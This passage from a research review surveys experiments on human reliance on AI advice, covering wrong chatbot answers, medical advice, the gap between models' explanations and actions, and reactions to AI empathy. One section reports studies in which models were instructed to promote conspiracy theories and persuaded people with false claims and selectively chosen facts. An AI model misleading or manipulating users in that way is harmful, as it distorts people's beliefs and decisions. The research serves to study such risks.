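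Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this "cannot be read as sensible delegation to a reliable tool", but the participants didn't know the tool was unreliable. Someone who has mostly had good answers from chatbots has some reason to expect a good answer about a film. In Studies 1a and 1b, a wrong answer was also penalized no more than a blank one, so people had nothing to gain by declining to answer. The results show that people relied on bad advice, but it is harder to say whether this was unreasonable given what they knew.

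### Money at stake

In Studies 2 to 4, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Studies 3 and 4, they saw a reminder of this before every question. Study 4 also displayed the AI's answer automatically instead of only when participants asked for it.

| Study | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
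|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Studies 3 and 4, money raised the share of declined questions by roughly four to nine percentage points, whether or not people had AI. The researchers had predicted this increase, but they had also expected AI to weaken it and found no sign that it did. Money also made people consult the AI less. In Study 3, they asked it about 4.5 of the six questions on average, instead of 5.3. They got more answers right as a result, but still fewer than people without AI.

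Under this payment rule, people should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. In the paid half of Study 3, people without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, and lost an average of half a cent per question. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost an average of six cents per question. Larger sums might make people more careful, but money doesn't help them recognise errors.

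In an experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave one group 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the other group, and followed its correct advice slightly more often.

The same people also became much better at solving puzzles alone, so this result may not reflect better judgment of the advice. On one puzzle without the chatbot, 64% of them were right, compared with 42% of the other group. When the chatbot was wrong, the figures were 46% and 31%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the group with pay and feedback and by about 12 points in the other group, though this comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. Pay and feedback may have made people think harder about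 the puzzles without protecting them from bad advice. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

### Feedback on an adviser's record

Jones and colleagues tested feedback without money. In each of their four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed one in two and an unhelpful one in none. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

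Participants learned the right answer after every conversation in Experiment 1 and never learned it in Experiment 2. Both experiments ended with a question the participant had been unsure about. Experiment 3 assigned feedback at random among 420 students. It ended with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how often people switched to the adviser's answer in that last conversation.

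| Experiment | Last question | Feedback | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Least sure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Least sure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Most sure, and right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Most sure, and right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

When people got feedback, they relied much more on the adviser that had been right. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

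The 67% is the share of people who trusted a previously perfect adviser and switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. They had been 95% confident on average in their original answer, but feedback had just shown them that two of their four other confident answers were wrong, while the adviser had been right all four times. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Switching was therefore reasonable, although the researchers had chosen a question on which it would lead to a wrong answer.

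People without feedback had some ability to spot false arguments. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, they ended up with its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But rejecting some of an adviser's arguments didn't make them more wary of it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

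Feedback may work without making people think about the adviser's character. In Experiment 3, some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line message naming an answer. Fewer people followed it, but feedback still had an effect. With feedback, 25% followed the message when its record was perfect and 6% when it had always been wrong. People in Experiment 1 couldn't tell why an adviser was often wrong, even when they noticed that it was. They gave nearly equal ratings to honest error and deliberate deception as explanations, although the researchers had instructed the adviser to mislead them.

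Users seldom get feedback this quickly or clearly. The tenant might learn the real deadline months later or never.

### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone got feedback. Participants held the adviser's answer after 83% of conversations with GPT-5 and 65% of those with a person, including conversations in which they already agreed with the adviser. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, before it had a track record, participants adopted GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a person's 50% of the time. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI, but 94% of those with GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI.

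On the last question, 90% of people switched to GPT-5's answer if it had a perfect record, compared with 55% if it had been wrong half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People may have given human advisers less credit for correct answers because the advisers often explained those answers poorly.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. Their fairest comparison partly supports this. When GPT-5 had no track record and was as likely to be wrong as right, people adopted its answer in 74% of disagreements. A perfect record raised that by 16 points, and a record of half wrong answers lowered it by 19. The rise is less certain because it depends on which first conversations the researchers use as the baseline.

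This doesn't mean that people trust chatbots more than experts. The human advisers were members of the public who often knew little about the subject they were arguing about, whereas the tenant might otherwise consult a housing lawyer.

### Medical answers with the model's own mistakes

Planted errors may differ from the ones models make by themselves. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used errors of the second kind. They took 150 questions and doctors' replies from the online forum HealthTap and had GPT-3, a much older model, answer the same questions. Four doctors rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers labelled 56% of them high accuracy and 44% low accuracy.

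In one of three experiments, 96 people without medical training each read ten questions and one answer to each question. They didn't know who had written the answers.

| Rating | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness, 1 to 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice, 1 to 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and the small differences could be due to chance. Shekar and colleagues conclude that people trust inaccurate medical advice too much.

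The labels make this conclusion doubtful. Each doctor answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether an answer was accurate, and one "yes" and three "maybes" were enough for the low-accuracy label. Some answers with that label may therefore have been incomplete or debatable rather than wrong. The doctors also appear to have known that an AI had written the answers. Six other doctors, who rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy. Doctors who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower. The lay readers' ratings were therefore close to those of the blinded doctors.

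The doctors' answers also set a low standard. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, notes that doctors tend to write on such forums as volunteers, so these may not have been their best answers. One reply about taping fingers for American football had several spelling mistakes. Readers found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which may have lowered their ratings, although nobody tested this by rewriting the answers.

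Readers judged 95% of the better AI answers valid and 87% of the worse ones, so they were only slightly able to tell the two groups apart.

### Whether true claims persuade better

If true claims were more persuasive than false ones, people would have some protection against wrong answers even without feedback. Jones and colleagues looked for this difference in persuasiveness across their four experiments, using only conversations in which the adviser's track record couldn't explain it. When the AI disagreed with people, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 71% of the time if it was wrong.

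Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were already confident. The truth had an estimated advantage of one percentage point for someone who was 50% confident in their first answer, and 17 points for someone who was 90% confident. Confidence made people harder to talk out of a right answer, but only slightly harder to talk out of a wrong one. The truth had no advantage in the one-line messages. A true claim seems to persuade better mainly when the listener knows enough to find the flaw in a false one, and people who ask a chatbot for help often lack that knowledge.

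Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments fit this pattern. They found no consistent advantage for the truth among people who were unsure about a theory. In the first experiment, participants rated their belief in their theories at 55 out of 100 on average. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version had about the same effects. An AI with web access fact-checked the theories and classed 91% as false. Arguments against a theory shifted belief by 40 points or more in 16% of people, compared with 7% for arguments in favour.

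When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its arguments for conspiracies raised belief by 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered it by 11. In 15% of conversations, it failed to argue for the theory and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it was still 64% as persuasive as before, even though only about 6% of its checkable claims across all these conversations were false. It persuaded people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Someone who checked every sentence of such an argument might find nothing wrong and still reach a false conclusion.

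The models that made more false claims were not more persuasive. When told to promote conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 41% of the time and raised belief by 23 points. Grok 4 made them 82% of the time and raised belief by 21 points, while Gemini 3 Pro made them 89% of the time and raised belief by 16 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions and lowered belief by 14 points.

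Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their views more, in whichever direction the model argued, while frequent users changed theirs less. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking did better when the chatbot was wrong, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues they were harder to persuade. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability had no such advantage. These are correlations, so they don't show that making someone less trusting or more reflective would help.

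### Accepting every answer from a 95%-accurate model

This example again uses a model that answers 95% of questions correctly. One user accepts everything it writes, while a more sceptical user rejects half of its wrong answers but also a tenth of its right ones. After rejecting an answer, the sceptical user relies on their own knowledge and gets the question right 40% of the time. The table compares the two users on 1,000 ordinary questions and on 100 questions that a researcher chose because the model gets them wrong.

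| User | Correct on 1,000 ordinary questions | Correct on 100 questions the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 950 (95%) | 0 (0%) |
| Sceptic | 903 (90.3%) | 20 (20%) |

On the ordinary questions, the sceptic accepts 855 of the 950 right answers and rejects 95, but still answers 38 of those 95 questions correctly. They also reject 25 of the 50 wrong answers and answer 10 of those questions correctly, for a total of 903 correct. The researcher's set makes the sceptic look wiser, but in ordinary use the sceptic makes almost twice as many mistakes.

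Suppose a user rejects a share *a* of the model's wrong answers and a share *b* of its right ones, and has a chance *q* of being right after rejecting an answer. If 5% of the model's answers are wrong, rejection gains 0.05 × *a* × *q* correct answers per question and loses 0.95 × *b* × (1 − *q*), compared with accepting everything. When *q* is 0.4, rejection produces a net gain only if *a* is more than 28.5 times *b*. The sceptic rejects wrong answers only five times as often as right ones, which is far below that threshold.

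The balance changes if the user can look up the answer, because *q* then approaches 1 and a user who rejects a right answer loses little more than time. It also changes if one mistake does more harm than a correct answer does good. For example, a tenant who could lose their home by missing a court date should check an answer even if it is 95% likely to be right.

Shaw and Nave's results allow a similar calculation for real people. If participants treated a 95%-accurate chatbot as they treated the one in the experiment, they would get 0.95 × 71.0% + 0.05 × 31.5%, or about 69%, of the puzzles right, compared with 45.8% alone. The chatbot would help them on average if it was right more than about 36% of the time. People might behave differently with a more reliable chatbot, so these are rough estimates.

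A high rate of accepting wrong answers doesn't show how often people are misled. Someone who accepts 80% of a model's wrong answers will adopt a wrong answer on only 4% of questions if the model is wrong on 5%. To find out whether people are judging the advice, researchers also need to know how often people accept right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues gave almost no right answers, so their experiments can't show whether people would have told right answers from wrong ones. The confidence of 76 out of 100 was far too high when 10% of the answers were correct, but it would have been too low if 95% had been correct.

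A model's usual accuracy is a weaker reason to trust it on subjects where it does badly, as Step 3.5 Flash did on film details. People can learn to recognise those subjects only if they find out which answers were wrong. In Experiment 2 by Jones and colleagues, 89% of participants followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row, but without feedback they may have had no good reason to suspect it.

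The 61% who followed the same kind of adviser with feedback did have a reason to reject its advice. If a model is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all four questions wrong in about one of every 160,000 sets of four. These people had seen strong evidence that the adviser was unreliable, and because there were only two options, that evidence favored the other one.

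## Tests of whether a good explanation goes with successful action

People who can explain clearly how to prepare for a court hearing have often prepared for one or watched others do it. A tenant who gets a clear explanation from a chatbot may therefore let it write the statement for the judge, or follow its advice and expect the hearing to go well. Describing a skill correctly doesn't prove that a person or model has it, but it could be a useful sign. To test whether it is, researchers compare how well models explain tasks with how well they perform them. They also give people a model to consult and measure how well those people perform the tasks.

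### Actions that work and explanations that don't

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Camilo Chacón Sartori had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 improve two kinds of computer system, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a check. In each round, the model received measurements of the system, proposed an explanation for what was limiting performance, chose a change from a fixed list and received the result. Chacón Sartori scored the action as successful if it improved performance and, separately, the explanation as correct if the measurement it referred to changed as the model had predicted.

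The first task was to make ten small programs run faster by giving extra instructions to the compiler, the software that translates source code for the processor. The model had 12 options and only three noisy measurements to guide it, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast cache memory. The second task was to improve the training of a small image-recognition network by changing its hyperparameters, the settings that control training. For this task, the model had 24 options and direct information on how the network's errors were changing.

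| Task | Actions that worked | Explanations that held up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler instructions | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Hyperparameters | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

One program ran up to 1.3% faster after changes meant to reduce cache misses, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. In the training task, the model correctly identified that a new training method had made the network unstable. It then chose a standard remedy, a cap on the size of the network's adjustments, and the error score rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

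The two differences are 61 points apart, with a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91. The direction of the swing is much more certain than its size, and the interval doesn't apply to other tasks. Chacón Sartori suggests that the swing depends on how much information the model has. With poor measurements, it falls back on rules of thumb from its training, which often work for reasons it can't detect. With good measurements, it can identify the problem from the data but still has to pick a remedy. However, the tasks also differed in difficulty, the number of options and how much people have written about them. A better test would degrade the measurements within one task and keep everything else the same.

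The scores are also rough, with an uncertainty that Chacón Sartori puts at 10 to 15 points. The compiler task had only three measurements, so a correct explanation involving anything else would have counted as wrong. A follow-up test varied how many earlier rounds the model could see. The model's actions succeeded 33% of the time with five rounds and 20% with ten, and the paper doesn't explain why these rates are so far below 72%.

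Even if the headline figures are right, they don't show whether a correct explanation makes a successful action more likely. In the compiler task, the action and the explanation could both have succeeded in 13% to 41% of rounds. At the low end, actions would have succeeded 32% of the time when the explanation was right and every time it was wrong. At the high end, they would have succeeded every time the explanation was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. Anyone who wants to judge skill by explanations needs to know which case is closer to the truth.

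*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on strategy problems about sellers who compete over where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in 37 of 135 cases and carried one out in only one. The newer GPT-5-mini described one in 36 cases and carried one out in 20, and the published figures imply that it did both in eight. It therefore acted correctly in 22% of the cases it had described correctly and in 12% of the others. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, and most correct descriptions still came with the wrong action.

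### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers make a similar inference when they set exams. A few questions can show whether a student understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this reasoning may fail for language models.

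Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every possible example as valid or invalid. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that separates the correct interpretation from every mistaken one a person might hold, so a person who answers all of them correctly must have the right interpretation. This guarantee doesn't extend to a model that can misunderstand the concept in a way people never do. Such a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

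"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they misjudged whether something was an example of it about 28% of the time. They failed 40% of the time both when producing an example and when editing one. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

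Mancoridis and colleagues published a 55% error rate for judging examples, after doubling the raw rate so that guessing would score 100%. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. The post halves all three published rates, but the researchers had doubled only the rate for judging examples, so the other two, both 40%, should not be halved.

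The post's other objections are stronger. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not guarantee understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues describe mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't test any people. Their results therefore can't show that the gap between defining a concept and using it is wider in models than in humans. They do show that a definition was a poor guide to what these models could do. The models defined nearly every concept correctly, so a reader could hardly have used the definitions to tell which concepts a model would misuse.

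The researchers also checked whether models agreed with themselves. They asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then showed it the text in a new conversation and asked whether it was an example. Halving the reported scores gives a contradiction rate of 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering. In a second test, models wrote new questions about a concept they had got right, answered them and graded the answers. o3-mini's grade was inconsistent with its answer 33% of the time. The error in such cases could be in either the answer or the grade. Claude, for example, correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then disagreed with its own answer.

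*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) makes a similar argument from models that explained how to compare decimals but couldn't reliably say whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. It attributes this gap to structural limits in how language models represent symbols and carry out procedures. If these limits are as basic as the paper suggests, newer models should show much the same gap.

### Newer models and whole jobs

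Newer tests look for gaps like those Mancoridis and colleagues studied, but don't replicate their test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared questions about what a character in a story knows with questions that require using that information to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On one set of stories, models scored 21 to 72 points lower on the second kind. Extra help in the prompt or further training closed part of the gap, so some of the failures didn't reflect a fixed limit.

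The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible causes of gaps between explanation and action. A model may lack the ability, may have it but not use it unprompted, or may represent the relevant facts without connecting them to its choice of action. Some evidence supports the second cause. Models may reason about other people's beliefs only when a story looks like a test of that skill, and they sometimes give the standard answer even when the story has been changed so that it no longer fits. The cause matters to users because a better prompt might help only if the model already has the ability.

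*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found a much smaller gap when it tested models on decisions about cancer care. Models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but chose something else in only 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. Even this may overstate how often they had identified the correct step, since a model that lists many options will sometimes include the right one by luck. The most cautious models had the largest gaps, but a small gap did not mean good decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap largely because it committed to an action more readily, and that action was often wrong.

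*Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) tested whether models could discover rules in the game Minecraft and use them to build working circuits. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded 26% of the time. Hints about what to look for roughly doubled every model's success rate, but models still had trouble with spatial reasoning, writing code and keeping track of long tasks. Some of the failed circuits looked correct, so an observer would have had to run them to find the fault.

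Paid work gives a broader measure of practical skill. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The projects include product design, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work would be acceptable to a reasonable client and meets the brief at least as well as the professional's.

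In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high-effort setting, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. A client who judged agents by their explanations in 2025 would have badly overestimated them, because models already did very well on tests of knowledge. That client would overestimate Claude Fable 5.2 by less, although it still failed more than half of the projects.

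These percentages don't apply to all remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to the client, physical labour or a long wait to judge the result. Their evaluators also had a professional's finished version to compare with the agent's. A client who hires an agent instead of a professional has no such version, and may accept poor work because it looks finished.

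### Generalising from one answer to the next

People rarely have a model's test scores for the exact job they want done, so they extrapolate from answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test problems in subjects from law to logic.

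For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. To find more informative pairs, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. The predicted chance that people would change their estimates was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to an easy question about colour did little to raise people's estimates of how a model would do on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer lowered them.

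Inferring from one correct answer that someone can answer related questions is sensible with people, but it can mislead with models. Participants who saw a model calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama 2, an early open model, got the economics question right and the arithmetic question wrong. It also tracked one player's position through a series of swaps in a football match, then failed on an almost identical problem.

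A more capable model can be worse for its users. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user might correctly restrict the first model to arithmetic but trust the second with all three. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the weaker model correctly answers every question the user gives it, and the stronger one answers two-thirds correctly. The stronger model answers more questions correctly in total, so whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm the wrong answers do.

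The researchers then scored eight real models on how well people's expectations matched their performance. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first, at 0.569. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first, at 0.392. They conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people expect too much of them.

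The evidence for this is thin. The scores differ by only 0.013, and the expectations were BERT's predictions for people who had seen a single answer. The scoring method also hides GPT-4's main advantage, because it weights wrong answers so heavily that it mostly measures how much people doubt them, however few there are. People would have been a little over 60% confident in either model's wrong answers. But if, hypothetically, GPT-4 got 15 questions in 100 wrong and Alpaca got 60 wrong, GPT-4's users would run into far fewer errors. The examples of failed generalisation are more convincing than the ranking, though newer models may not make the same mistakes.

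### Explanations as evidence that an answer is right

A full explanation gives people more information than a bare answer, but it may persuade them without helping them judge whether the answer is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with five groups of about 25 high-school graduates each. Each participant judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. They knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem themselves.

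One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw an argument for it, the model's reasoning trace (the text it generated while working on the problem), a summary of that trace, or arguments both for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Argument for it | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
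| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They judged 60% of answers correctly, as did people who saw arguments on both sides, compared with 54% for people who saw only the answer. False trust, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47%, in the answer-only group. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations made people accept answers whether or not they were right, and that only arguments on both sides helped people tell the difference.

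People who saw arguments on both sides were the least likely to accept wrong answers, so this format could be the best choice when a mistake would be serious. But each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so the seven-point improvement over a bare answer could easily be due to chance, as could the four-point rise among people who saw a one-sided argument. All the explanations seem to have helped a little, but nobody became good at spotting errors.

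People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. After each problem, they said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, and they said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided arguments and 57% of the time for the reasoning traces. But a different model wrote the arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so they couldn't be a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers. People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. Yet they judged only 56% of answers correctly when they found the trace helpful, compared with 67% when they didn't. An explanation that feels clear may lead people to stop looking for mistakes, although they may also have called traces helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

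### From the model's answer to the user's action

A correct explanation helps the tenant only if it leads to the right letter or a better hearing. For that, the tenant has to tell the chatbot the relevant facts, notice the good advice and act on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a chatbot's potential benefit is lost in these steps.

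In one study, 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of medical problems that might come up at home, such as a sudden severe headache. They had to decide what kind of care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Doctors had written the ten cases and agreed on the right level of care for each. Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each consulted one model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth could use anything except a study chatbot, and most people in it used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, such as the National Health Service's.

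When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. In each group of people using those models, participants named a relevant condition at most 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care at most 44.2% of the time. People who didn't use the models chose the level of care about as well as those who did, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

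The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, roughly 26 percentage points less often than when they had the whole description. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out important details. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would normally ask about symptoms the patient hadn't thought to mention, but these models often didn't get the information they needed.

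The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of them correct. Participants listed 1.33, 39% of them correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others ignored good advice, so some of the failures came from under-reliance. In the puzzle experiments, by contrast, people usually adopted the single answer the chatbot gave.

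The comparison may somewhat exaggerate the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed was relevant, which favours models if they give longer lists than people do. Participants were also reading about invented symptoms, and might describe their own more fully or decide more carefully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But stronger medical knowledge alone wouldn't fix the problem, since these models already identified nearly all the conditions when given the facts.

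Such failures are also hard to predict without involving people. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which their users scored below 20%. When another model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the human participants did. It also did poorly on different cases than people did.

Good advice on manual work can still fail when people try to carry it out with their hands. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on biology tasks for eight weeks. All could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models of mid-2025. Access to the models made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. However, few people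 in either group completed them, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and those with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a movement from a video than from a description.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants who had the models became less confident that the models were helping, while those without them became more confident that the models would have helped. Only the first group could judge the models' advice against weeks of laboratory results.

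## Studies of AI answers about feelings, taste and lived experience

Descriptions of tastes and feelings are harder to check than laboratory advice. It seems reasonable to trust a person more than a model on these subjects, since only the person can have enjoyed a cake or grieved for a parent. Researchers have tested whether people trust models less on such subjects, but it is harder to test whether they should.

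### Recommendations about taste and pleasure

In experiments with more than 3,000 people, run before ChatGPT existed, Longoni and Cian (*Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts*, 2022) found that shoppers favoured a machine's recommendation when they cared about useful qualities and a person's when they cared about pleasure. In one experiment, participants chose between a property picked by an estate agent's algorithm and one picked by a human agent. According to Darden, the business school where Cian teaches, participants who thought about practical qualities chose the algorithm's pick 60% of the time, while those who thought about how much fun it would be to live there chose the human agent's pick 76% of the time.

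People's beliefs about a source even affected how they rated food. *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations—or Resist Them* (2020), the researchers' own summary, describes a test in which each participant ate one of two identical chocolate cakes. People who believed an AI had selected the ingredients rated their cake as less tasty but healthier.

The effect had limits. People who wanted a recommendation matched to their unusual preferences favoured a human even for practical products. For pleasurable products, people accepted a recommendation from an AI and a human working together as readily as one from a human alone. Longoni and Cian did not claim that the underlying belief was correct, and noted that food companies already used AI to create flavours.

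In *The Impact of Humans vs. AI Recommendation on Consumer Reactions*, Mazzù, Andria and colleagues (2025) found that people were more willing to follow an AI than a human expert on products they could judge before buying. On products they could judge only by using them, it made no difference who gave the recommendation, unless the researchers described the human as an exceptionally experienced and reputable expert, in which case people preferred the human.

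Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, asked 283 people whose advice they would want on ten topics, from 0 (strongly prefer AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). Relationships scored highest, at 81, and technology lowest, at 46. But people wanted a human more for law (66) and finance (63) than for entertainment (59) or cooking (54), although the last two are matters of taste. They may want a human when a mistake would have serious consequences, whether or not the question calls for experience.

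### The same message with different labels

People who say they want human advice may still like a model's advice once they read it. Researchers separate the effect of the words from the effect of the source by giving everyone AI-written messages but telling some people that a human wrote them.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received a reply. When they believed a person had written the reply, they rated it as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. People who suspected that their human correspondent had used AI found the reply less empathic.

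In Study 1a of Rubin et al. (2025), 725 participants waited 60 seconds while an AI or another participant supposedly wrote to them. Being told that the reply came from an AI rather than a person changed their empathy ratings by 0.34 of a standard deviation. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the study with a newer model and 272 people and found a difference of 0.47. Zhao's text and statistical output give different average ratings, but both averages are above 8 out of 10 even for replies that people believed an AI had written.

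Yin, Jia and Wakslak, in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), also varied who really wrote the reply. Participants recorded themselves describing a complex situation in their lives, and either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another participant replied. The researchers then told the recipients, truthfully or not, that the reply came from a person or from Bing Chat. cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a statistics course page, reanalyses the data from 455 people. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, by 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, but believing that a reply came from AI lowered the rating by 0.68 points. The researchers' university, USC (2024), says in a news release that the two effects essentially cancelled out. People who knew they were reading a chatbot's reply therefore felt about as heard as people who knew they were reading a stranger's. Believing that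 a reply came from AI lowered ratings less among people with a more positive view of AI.

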